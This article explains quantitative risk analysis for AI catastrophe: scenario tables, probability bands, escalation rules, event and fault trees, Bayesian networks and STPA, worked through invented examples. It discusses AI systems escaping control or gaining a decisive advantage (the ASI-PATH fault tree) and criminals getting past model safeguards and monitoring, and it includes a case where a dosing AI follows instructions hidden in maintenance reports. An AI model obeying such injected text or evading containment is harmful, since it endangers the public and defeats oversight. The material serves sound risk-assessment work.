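# Quantitative risk analysis of AI catastrophe under deep uncertainty

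## What is being estimated, and why the uncertainty is deep

Quantitative risk analysis means estimating in numbers how likely harms are and how large they would be, and stating the uncertainty. Engineers developed it in the nuclear and aerospace industries, and banks and insurers have their own versions. Its use on AI is recent and unsettled. The European Union's Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models calls on developers who sign it to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

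The hardest case is AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm that AI causes or that people cause with its help. Examples include a cyberattack on a power grid using AI-written code, the release of a pathogen that an AI system helped design, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and the inputs to an estimate can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

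### Risk as a list of scenarios

Work on AI risk has largely adopted the definition in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which says that analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers form a table in which each row gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. The figures below are invented.

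| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted ransomware shuts down hospitals | 2% | 100 | 2.31% |
| AI-assisted attack blacks out a region in winter | 0.3% | 10,000 | 0.31% |
| AI-assisted release of an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 10 million | 0.01% |

The last column adds up the chances row by row, starting from the bottom, assuming that at most one of these events happens in a year. Plotting these totals against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

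People often define risk more simply, as probability times consequence. In the table, that gives 2 + 30 + 1,000, or 1,032 expected deaths a year. Yet no year in this invented world has close to 1,032 deaths. Almost every year has none, and 97% of the figure comes from a row with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Kaplan and Garrick rejected this definition because it treats a rare, enormous loss and a frequent, small one as the same thing. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that the average is not enough for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as most people would with ten million deaths in the bottom row.

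The table is also incomplete, because nobody can list every scenario. Critics of an early study of reactor safety made this complaint. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a row called "other" and estimate its probability like any of the rest, using the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing of the kind has happened yet. That evidence is stronger when the record is longer. If the true chance of an unlisted catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none in five years (0.9⁵), but only about a 0.5% chance of seeing none in fifty. Kaplan and Garrick's reply is logically sound, but the record for highly capable AI is short and comes from weaker systems than those whose risk analysts want to estimate, so the probability in the "other" row remains very uncertain.

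### What a probability means when there is nothing to count

The "0.01%" in the bottom row cannot be a count of past events. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by distinguishing two ideas that are both called probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is given what they know. To fix the scale, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, well mixed. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has that a blind draw will give number 632 or lower. The person can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never.

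The scale also works for ranges. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assessor who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. The lower end matches the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and the upper end matches the chance of getting heads in a single toss.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish statistics, the study of data, from probability, the tool for situations in which data are missing. They therefore see a lack of data as a reason to use probability, despite the common objection that analysts have too little data to use it at all.

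An analyst who is unsure of a frequency can describe that doubt with a probability distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values. Suppose that five values for the yearly chance of some catastrophe seem equally plausible: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median, the middle value, is 0.1%. The mean is

(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.2%,

or 22 times the median. Nine-tenths of the mean comes from the single highest value. Change that value from 10% to 20% and the mean nearly doubles, while the median stays where it was.

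Both the median and the mean are valid figures. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the right figure for a bet on whether the event will happen because, as Kaplan and Garrick show, a person's probability for a single trial is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by how strongly the person believes in each. When the possible frequencies span orders of magnitude, an analyst who reports only the median can therefore understate the chance of the event by a large factor.

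The median and mean also differ in real data. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similar. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. This mean is an average across people rather than across one person's beliefs, so the argument about bets does not automatically apply. Whether it applies depends on how much trust the highest answers deserve.

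### Chance, parameters and models

Three kinds of ignorance can make these estimates uncertain. One example is the estimated risk from criminals who use an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick employees into giving away their passwords.

Suppose everyone knows that each email has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. A batch of 1,000 will produce one success on average, but some batches will produce none and a few will produce three or more. This chance variation is also called aleatory uncertainty. Paté-Cornell's example is a fair die. The thrower knows the odds exactly but still cannot predict which face will come up, and more research would not help.

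In practice nobody knows that the rate is 0.1%. It might be 0.01% or 1%, just as the die might be loaded. This is parameter uncertainty, and evidence can reduce it. For AI it is often very large. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI help would change each input to a model of an attack. Their estimates varied much more for quantities (how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how much damage follows) than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The estimates also spread further apart as the tasks used to measure the AI system's ability became harder, so they diverged most for the most capable systems, which matter most for a catastrophe.

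There is also model uncertainty, because the calculation itself may have the wrong structure or leave something out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a simple model that treats every phishing attempt as a separate draw with the same odds. Real attackers learn, and their first 100 failures shape the 101st attempt. For illustration, if the success rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach in 200 attempts is 18%. If the attackers learn enough from the first 100 to raise their rate to 1% for the second 100, the chance is 67%. An analyst who measured the initial rate perfectly but assumed it stayed constant would underestimate the chance of a breach by a factor of almost four.

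Analysts usually handle parameter uncertainty by putting wide ranges on the inputs. This helps much less with model uncertainty, because an analyst who has not considered that attackers can learn has no reason to widen the relevant range.

### Deep uncertainty

Kaplan and Garrick expected two rational people with the same evidence to arrive at the same risk. Under deep uncertainty, this expectation fails in practice. According to *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014), deep uncertainty arises when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which model links their actions to the consequences or which probabilities to use in it. RAND's page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Disagreements over models and probabilities affect the risk estimate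 itself, while disagreements over values matter most when deciding how much risk is tolerable.

AI catastrophe meets both parts of the definition. Jackson and colleagues observe that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters. This disagreement has several causes.

One reason the uncertainty is deep is the lack of past cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Past cases can partly anchor an estimate of cybercrime risk, but misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, has no comparable base rate, and the experts disagreed more about it. The uncertainty is therefore deeper for some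 kinds of catastrophe than for others. An analyst can use data to estimate some parts of a cyberattack that have no counterpart in a loss-of-control scenario.

The technology is also hard to describe and keeps changing. A reactor has a blueprint, and engineers can list most of the ways its parts might fail. Developers train an AI model by fitting billions of internal values to data, which, as Touzet and colleagues explain, leaves them without a complete account of its internal logic. Laboratory tests give only limited assurance about how a model will behave elsewhere. By the time anyone has gathered good evidence about one model, a more capable one may have replaced it.

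The probability of deliberate harm, unlike that of an earthquake, depends on people who react to defenses. Attackers look for routes that defenders have neglected, so a safeguard that blocks one scenario can make another more likely, and a rate measured last year may describe tactics that attackers have since dropped.

Finally, the theory is in dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces disagreements about AI risk to the kinds of claim at their root. For existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, causal claims made up 40% of the roots, against 29% of the premises used for comparison. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of the premises, while value judgements made up 11% of the roots and 17% of the premises. On this evidence, the disagreement is mostly about how the world works and what will happen next, and more polling of the same people will not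 resolve it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Published estimates differ partly because they cover different events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) judged in May and June 2026 that an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths was more likely than not by 2050. Kauk reports a median estimate of 5% from a survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which specified no date.

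Other well-known estimates are for events that are not clearly defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation includes a time period or a number of deaths.

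"More likely than not" and 5% are compatible because they are probabilities of different events. Extinction would also count as an event with at least 50 deaths, so a consistent forecaster must give such an event at least as high a probability as extinction over the same period. Averaging the two figures would not estimate the probability of either event.

Differences in definition do not explain the whole spread, though. The 1,321 researchers all answered the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A 2022 forecasting tournament also specified a date, asking for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, not only AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median estimate of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

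A narrower spread of estimates would not be proof of knowledge either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' training data probably included published polls and similar text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers may be close largely because the models learned from the same sources.

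### Why use numbers at all

Numbers are useful because analysts have to write down their assumptions to produce them, decision-makers can use them to compare one risk or safeguard with another, and later evidence can contradict them. But they can also suggest false precision. The 2.31% in the table above looks like a measurement although every input was made up, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numerical indicators too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Avoiding numbers also has a drawback, since a verdict such as "serious but unlikely" often mixes the facts with the expert's feelings about them, as Paté-Cornell notes, and the reader cannot separate the two.

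A full analysis goes through the following steps, often more than once:

1. Decide whether a quick screening is enough or the risk needs detailed analysis.
2. Set out the scenarios, event by event, from the first cause to the harm.
3. Obtain a probability or a range for each event, from data where they exist and from experts where they do not.
4. Combine these inputs into a distribution for the risk as a whole.
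5. Find out which inputs change the result most.
6. Set a tolerable level of risk and compare the result with it.
7. Decide what to do, including when the plausible range lies on both sides of that level.

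## Deciding when a risk needs detailed quantitative analysis

A developer cannot fully analyse every conceivable harm from every AI system, and usually has no need to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that international standards let an analyst express a risk in words, in scores or bands, or in probabilities, depending on the purpose. These three forms can serve as tiers of effort. The analyst starts with the form that takes the least work and moves up a tier (escalation) only when a more detailed answer is worth the extra work.

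### What each tier costs and delivers

Qualitative screening takes the least effort. A few people who know the system go through a list of questions and make a shortlist of the scenarios that need attention, with reasons. The shortlist is hard to compare with a numerical limit, because one team may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "moderate".

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) gave early advice on screening in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, written while the US standards agency NIST was preparing its first framework for AI risk. They expected some organisations to use triage to avoid the expense of assessing low-risk systems in depth, and they listed warning signs that triage questions could cover. These included whether a system could fail in many critical services at once, whether it has many high-impact uses beyond the intended one, whether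 it could help to improve the most advanced AI systems, and whether a badly specified goal could lead to large harm. They placed GPT-3 and PaLM, general-purpose models of that time, in a class with substantial potential for society-wide effects. Today's far more capable models also belong in that class and clearly need detailed analysis, so the remaining decision is which scenarios to analyse in detail.

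Barrett and colleagues' rating scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Both an event that kills one person and a catastrophe for a whole society can count as "high", so analysts can use a scale like this to identify serious scenarios but not to rank them.

In the middle tier, assessors assign each scenario to a probability band, often a factor of ten wide, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". This takes more time and expertise, because they must trace how the harm would occur and record their evidence. It gives them a rough ranking of the scenarios and a range for each that they can compare with a limit.

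A full probabilistic model takes the most effort. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts select representative scenarios and break each into the frequency of attempts, the chance of success and the size of the harm. They estimate the risk without AI from historical data, ask experts how much AI changes each input, and combine the answers by computer simulation. This produces a distribution, for example of yearly damage, which also helps identify the steps where a safeguard would do the most good. Much of the effort is the experts' time. They usually need a structured process and an experienced facilitator, and they struggle to give informed answers without test results or incident data. But building the model has some benefit even before anyone enters numbers, because it exposes missing evidence.

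### The escalation rule

A simple way to choose between these tiers is to compare the plausible range of a risk with a tolerability threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. The organisation should set the threshold before it sees the results.

- Stop if even the pessimistic end of the range is below the threshold.
- Act at once if even the optimistic end is above it.
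- Analyse further if the threshold lies inside the range and the answer could change the decision.

The following cases are invented. They share a threshold of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year for an AI-related event that kills at least 1,000 people.

A company plans to release a small AI model that translates museum signs. Its team puts the chance that anyone tries to use the model in a mass-casualty attack at no more than 1% a year, and the chance that the attempt then succeeds at no more than 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives a pessimistic bound of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the threshold of 1 in 10,000. The team can stop its analysis there, because more research could only confirm the decision to release.

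This bound covers only the routes to harm that the team thought of. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the team overlooked a route, and that this route would carry a yearly risk of 1%. That alone adds 0.02% to the yearly risk, twice the threshold. An oversight on that scale is hard to believe for a sign translator but quite plausible for a general-purpose model. A low bound is therefore a good reason to skip detailed analysis only if the system is simple enough for the team to trust its list of scenarios.

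Suppose an AI system controls chemical dosing at waterworks that supply 200 towns. Testers find that anyone who can file a maintenance report can hide instructions in it, which the system then follows. Even the most optimistic member of the team estimates a 2% chance that someone exploits this within a year, and a 5% chance that the attack then kills at least 1,000 people. The product is 0.1%, ten times the threshold, so the operator should disconnect the system from the dosing controls now. Further analysis may help in choosing a permanent repair, but the operator doesn't need it to decide whether to act. The operator does need to check quickly that disconnecting the system is safe, since the waterworks may no longer have staff who can set the doses by hand.

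A risk needs further analysis when the threshold falls within the range of plausible estimates. For example, a developer has a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The risk is the chance that criminals get past the model's safeguards within a year, multiplied by the chance that they then cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The team knows so little that it puts each chance anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. The risk could therefore be anywhere from 1 in a million to 100%, and the threshold lies within that range.

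More analysis is worth funding only if the result could change what the developer does, as it could if the developer would release the model openly at a low risk and withhold it at a high one. If the developer has already decided to supply only a few vetted customers, and would do so at any plausible level of risk, the analysis would change nothing. The same is true if no available study could narrow the uncertainty in either input before the decision is due.

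### A middle tier: probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the engineering practice of breaking an accident into events, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of PRA to AI that uses probability bands instead of exact probabilities. The researchers chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

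Assessors first choose one of eleven protocols. In the shallow ones, they assess broad groups of features, such as a system's reasoning abilities. In deeper ones, they examine individual features, consider how two features might combine to create a new risk, or trace how harm spreads through society. For a standard assessment, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a protocol that includes combinations of features but leaves out the spread of harm.

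The assessors then go through the features one by one and write scenarios in which each leads to harm. They rate the severity of each scenario on six levels and its likelihood on nine, most of them a factor of ten wide. The likelihood refers to a harm of that severity within a fixed period, such as one year or five. To estimate it, they break the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula:

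P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor assumes the previous step has happened, so the assessor does not have to treat the steps as independent. Suppose the chance that the capability exists is 10–100%, the chance of misuse given the capability is 1–10%, and the chance of the harm given misuse is 0.1–1%. Multiplying the lower ends gives 1 in a million, and the upper ends give 1 in 1,000. Each input is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Under the threshold above, this scenario would need further analysis.

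Test results can inform a single step of the formula. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that figure is partial evidence for the misuse step, but assessors must still judge how closely the test resembles real conditions. They must also allow for repeated attempts, because the 30% is a chance per attempt, not per year. The formula covers only misuse by people, so assessors would need a different middle step for a system that causes harm without anyone misusing it.

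A risk matrix then converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Here are the levels for two of the likelihood bands:

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Risk level if the chance is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tragic | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Severe | 700 | 2 | 4 |
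| Devastating | 40,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 5 | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 7 | 8 |

When a team does the assessment, its members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate still supported after discussion. A report card gives the highest risk level for each group of features and for the system overall. A second output shows the number of scenarios in each cell of the matrix, and a log records the reasoning.

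Reporting the highest level prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario. But because the highest level sets the score, examining more scenarios can raise a system's score but never lower it, so a careless assessment can make a system look safer than a careful one would. The score also doesn't reflect the combined risk. A hundred separate scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, together carry a risk of about 1%, but the report card gives them the same level as a single such scenario. Readers comparing two systems therefore also need the number of scenarios and the log.

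Wisakanto and colleagues say that even this middle tier takes substantial technical and organisational resources, and that the deeper protocols can be impractical for urgent decisions. They also expect somewhat imprecise results that different teams may not reproduce exactly. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's project website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, lists the supporting workbook as an early (alpha) version from November 2024.

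### What the law requires

Some developers must analyse catastrophic risks whatever their own screening suggests. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to model and estimate risks if their AI models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code lets developers give their estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, and the estimate may be qualitative. The Code's own examples include a label such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet the format requirement without giving a probability.

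The Code also requires a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people manage to evade. Under the escalation rule, a developer should therefore stop the analysis only when the pessimistic bound is well below the threshold.

According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and safeguards. The law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By their account, it sets a minimum size for the harm but no numerical threshold for how likely the event must be. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers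 to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. As Jackson and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues describe them, none of these laws specifies how detailed the analysis must be.

### How triage fails

Screening removes scenarios on little evidence, and its mistakes are hard to notice because nobody studies the removed scenarios afterward. Barrett and colleagues warned against concentrating on the most likely scenarios and against ignoring those whose probability or consequences nobody can yet measure, especially when the harm could be severe. The lack of an estimate for a severe scenario is a reason to move it up a tier.

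Wisakanto and colleagues propose going through a system's features in order, which helps a team find scenarios that it would otherwise miss. They acknowledge that ready-made categories and examples can narrow the assessors' imagination. A developer that selects and pays the assessor and defines the scope can also keep an awkward scenario out of the analysis without disputing any of the risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that such arrangements were common in early audits of AI systems that developers described as external.

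A sound screening can also go out of date. Barrett and colleagues advised repeating the assessment at project milestones and at least once a year. They recommended naming in advance the events that should prompt an earlier review, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected.

Bands can also hide very large differences in expected deaths. In the matrix above, an "extreme" event with a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 gets level 6. The low end of that cell is 3.5 million deaths at 1 in 10,000, or 350 expected deaths. The high end is almost 500 million deaths at 1 in 1,000, or about 500,000 expected deaths, which is about 1,400 times as many.

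The matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. An event with a 1 in 1,200 chance of killing 490 million people gets level 6. One with a 1 in 960,000 chance of killing 510 million gets level 7, although it is 800 times less likely and would kill only about 4% more people. Assessors can guard against this by reporting the underlying ranges next to the level, and by escalating any scenario near the edge of a band if a different level would change the decision.

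Finally, analysis can become a reason for delay. Wisakanto and colleagues warn of "analytical paralysis" when people wait for empirical evidence before acting. Suppose the developer in the software-flaw case leaves its model on open release during a six-month study. If the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe during the study is about 0.5%, as much as in fifty years at the threshold.

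Yet pausing every activity until its risk is clear would have serious drawbacks, since the pessimistic bound for a new technology is often high only because little is known about it. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline for the study and restrict access to the model until then. Before the study begins, the developer should also decide what it will do if the final range still includes the threshold.

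## Building the scenario model

The developer whose model finds flaws in software has two inputs so far: the chance that criminals get past the safeguards within a year, and the chance that they then cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The second covers many separate events, so nobody can judge it well as a single number. The developer needs a scenario, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a sequence of causal steps that links a source of risk to a harm.

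Suppose the harm is a winter blackout. The examples below give each step a single invented figure instead of a range, to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Event trees

An event tree starts with a trigger and branches wherever things can go well or badly. Here the trigger is criminals getting past the safeguards, which has a 20% chance of happening in a year. There is then a 50% chance that the developer's monitoring fails to cut them off in time, a 10% chance that they take over a power grid's control systems, and a 20% chance that the operators fail to restore power before 1,000 people die.

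| Path through the tree | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards hold | 80% | 80% |
| Criminals get past them, but monitoring cuts them off | 20% × 50% | 10% |
| Monitoring fails, but they cannot take over a grid | 20% × 50% × 90% | 9% |
| They take over a grid, but power returns in time | 20% × 50% × 10% × 80% | 0.8% |
| Power does not return in time | 20% × 50% × 10% × 20% | 0.2% |

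The probabilities of the three steps after the trigger multiply to 1%, which is the developer's second input. For every catastrophe, the tree also implies about four near misses in which a grid takeover ends in time. A few years without any takeover would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

Event trees need a clear starting point, and some AI scenarios have none. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected event trees in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* because people might lose control of an AI system gradually. Simple yes-or-no branches also leave out partial successes, such as a takeover of half the grid. Adding branches helps, but a tree with ten yes-or-no branch points can have 1,024 paths.

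### Fault trees and ASI-PATH

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts the catastrophe at the top and asks what would have to be true for it to happen, then asks the same about each answer. An AND gate means that all the conditions below it must hold, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. If the conditions are independent, the formulas for two of them are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂

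OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the blackout example, people die only if criminals can use the model AND take over a grid AND keep the power off long enough. Criminals could gain use of the model by getting past the safeguards and the monitoring, which has a chance of 20% × 50%, or 10%. Working backward, the team notices a second route, which is stealing a copy of the model. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the OR gate gives a 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% chance that criminals can use the model by at least one route. The yearly risk is then 14.5% × 10% × 20% = 0.29%, up from 0.2%.

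Nuclear engineers first used fault trees and event trees on a large scale in 1975. Jackson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that both work best when analysts can list most failures in advance. A fault tree also covers only the catastrophe the analyst puts at the top.

An early fault tree for AI is ASI-PATH, by Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

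- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Humans build a "seed" AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further down the tree, OR gates divide some of these conditions into alternatives. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain. Barrett and Baum added boxes labelled "other" at many of these points to cover routes that nobody has named.

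They also showed their uncertainty about the model's structure. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but did not know whether one would be enough or all four were necessary. They therefore drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Suppose each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance that safety fails is then 0.8% if any one measure is enough, since all four would have to fail, and 76% if all four are necessary, since a single failure would be enough.

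Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. They offered the tree as a guide to where the uncertainties lie and where an intervention, such as a review board for risky research, might help. They deliberately kept its scope narrow, so it excludes an AI agent that escapes its developer's control without becoming superintelligent.

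### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows show which nodes influence which others. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. This structure is useful when one fact affects several steps.

In the blackout example, that fact could be the skill of the criminals. Suppose 20% of the gangs that get past the safeguards are highly skilled:

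| | Highly skilled gang | Other gang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fails to cut the gang off | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| The gang can take over a grid | 42% | 2% | 10% |

The averages match the figures in the event tree, but the gangs that monitoring misses are more skilled than average. Skilled gangs account for 18 of the 50 percentage points in the first row (20% × 90%), so they make up 36% of the gangs that remain. The chance of a takeover at that point is therefore 36% × 42% + 64% × 2% = 16.4%, and the yearly risk is 0.33% instead of 0.2%. An event tree with 16.4% at that branch would give the same answer, but the network shows why 10% is wrong there.

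The same calculation can incorporate new evidence. If the developer learns that its monitoring missed an intruder, the probability that the intruder is highly skilled rises from 20% to 36%, and every estimate that depends on skill changes too.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous. They found that most of the cyber thresholds AI companies have published are yes-or-no tests of ability, with undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They suggest instead breaking a threshold into measurable parts, such as the quality of AI-written attack code, and making each part a node. Test results, incident reports and expert opinion supply the probabilities. The final node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and its probabilities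 would change as evidence arrives.

An analyst could also run the network backward by setting the final node to "intolerable" and seeing which causes become more likely. Jackson and colleagues work through phishing as a case study, but they do not propose a definitive threshold. Since no data set of intolerable outcomes exists for testing such a network, they suggest partial checks, such as whether its structure matches the known stages of an attack and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from the data available beforehand.

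Their case against the alternatives is partly overstated. They say Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, typically needs established historical data. But analysts can also draw from ranges that experts supply, as SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, does in its models of AI-assisted attacks. Analysts can also combine the two techniques by running a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network.

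Size is a more serious problem for these networks. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024, which is more than experts can estimate well.

Feedback is also difficult to model. Suppose attacks lead grid companies to repair flaws, the repairs lead criminals to change tactics, and the new tactics lead to different repairs. Arrows for these influences would form a loop, which a standard Bayesian network does not allow. Event trees and fault trees are poorly suited to loops too. An analyst can make a separate copy of each node for each month, so that January's attacks influence February's repairs, but this multiplies the number of inputs. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate attackers and defenders as agents who respond to each other, or keep the model simple and revise it often.

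### Hazards without a failed part

Suppose the developer's monitoring raises an alert 30 minutes after suspicious activity begins, as designed. Staff suspend the account ten minutes later, as their procedure requires. If the criminals' AI agent needs only 25 minutes to complete the attack, the suspension comes too late even though every part of the system worked. An analyst who looks only for broken parts could miss this kind of failure.

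Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Its users treat safety as a matter of control: someone acts on a process, receives feedback and tries to keep the process within safe limits. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Map who can act on what, and what feedback they receive.
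3. Look for unsafe control actions, including necessary actions that nobody takes and actions that come at the wrong time or in the wrong circumstances.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the blackout example, unsafe actions include suspending an account too late and suspending the wrong account. A grid company's own security team may use the same model to look for flaws and set off the same alert, and suspending its account would leave the grid less protected.

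Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They built the case from public documents, so their findings describe what companies disclose, which may differ from what companies do. One hazard they list is that safeguards no longer match the abilities of the model in use. They also found that the documents name someone with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. A numerical model built around attacks and broken safeguards could easily leave out a gap like that.

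STPA gives no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply them for loss of control. They also acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. The method's use on AI is also still limited in scope. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple control system and left systems with several AI agents or self-improving AI for later work.

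STPA is therefore most useful before the team assigns numbers. In the blackout example, it would lead the team to replace the vague step "monitoring fails" with two questions they can test, whether the alert arrives and whether the suspension takes effect before the attack is complete.

### Three structural errors

A model can have the wrong structure even when its individual estimates look reasonable. One common error is to put too many steps in a chain. Suppose an analyst assigns 80% to each of the six conditions in ASI-PATH. The product is 26%. If the right figure for each condition, given the ones before it, were 95%, the product would be 74%. Slight underestimates at each step compound into a large underestimate of the total. People also tend to judge a late step as if the earlier ones had not happened, even though the sixth condition may be very likely if the first five hold. Joe Carlsmith's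 six-premise argument about power-seeking AI is open to the same error.

A more detailed model is not necessarily better. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that the available data justify very complex models. Analysts can check a model by estimating several steps together as well as separately. If the two estimates differ widely, they should find out why before using either.

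Another error is to leave out alternative routes. The estimate for the blackout was 0.2% without theft and 0.29% with it. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but the effect on decisions can be larger. Suppose better monitoring would lower the chance of failing to cut the criminals off from 50% to 10%. This reduces the risk by a factor of five, to 0.04%, in the model without theft, but only by about half, to 0.14%, in the model with theft, because better monitoring does nothing about a stolen copy. A developer using the first model would greatly overestimate the value of spending on monitoring.

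Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. A model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, or ten pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. If high values tend to occur together, multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance that every step in a chain of necessary steps will succeed. When any one of several routes would be enough, assuming independence overestimates the risk, because the routes tend to succeed in the same cases and each extra route adds less risk.

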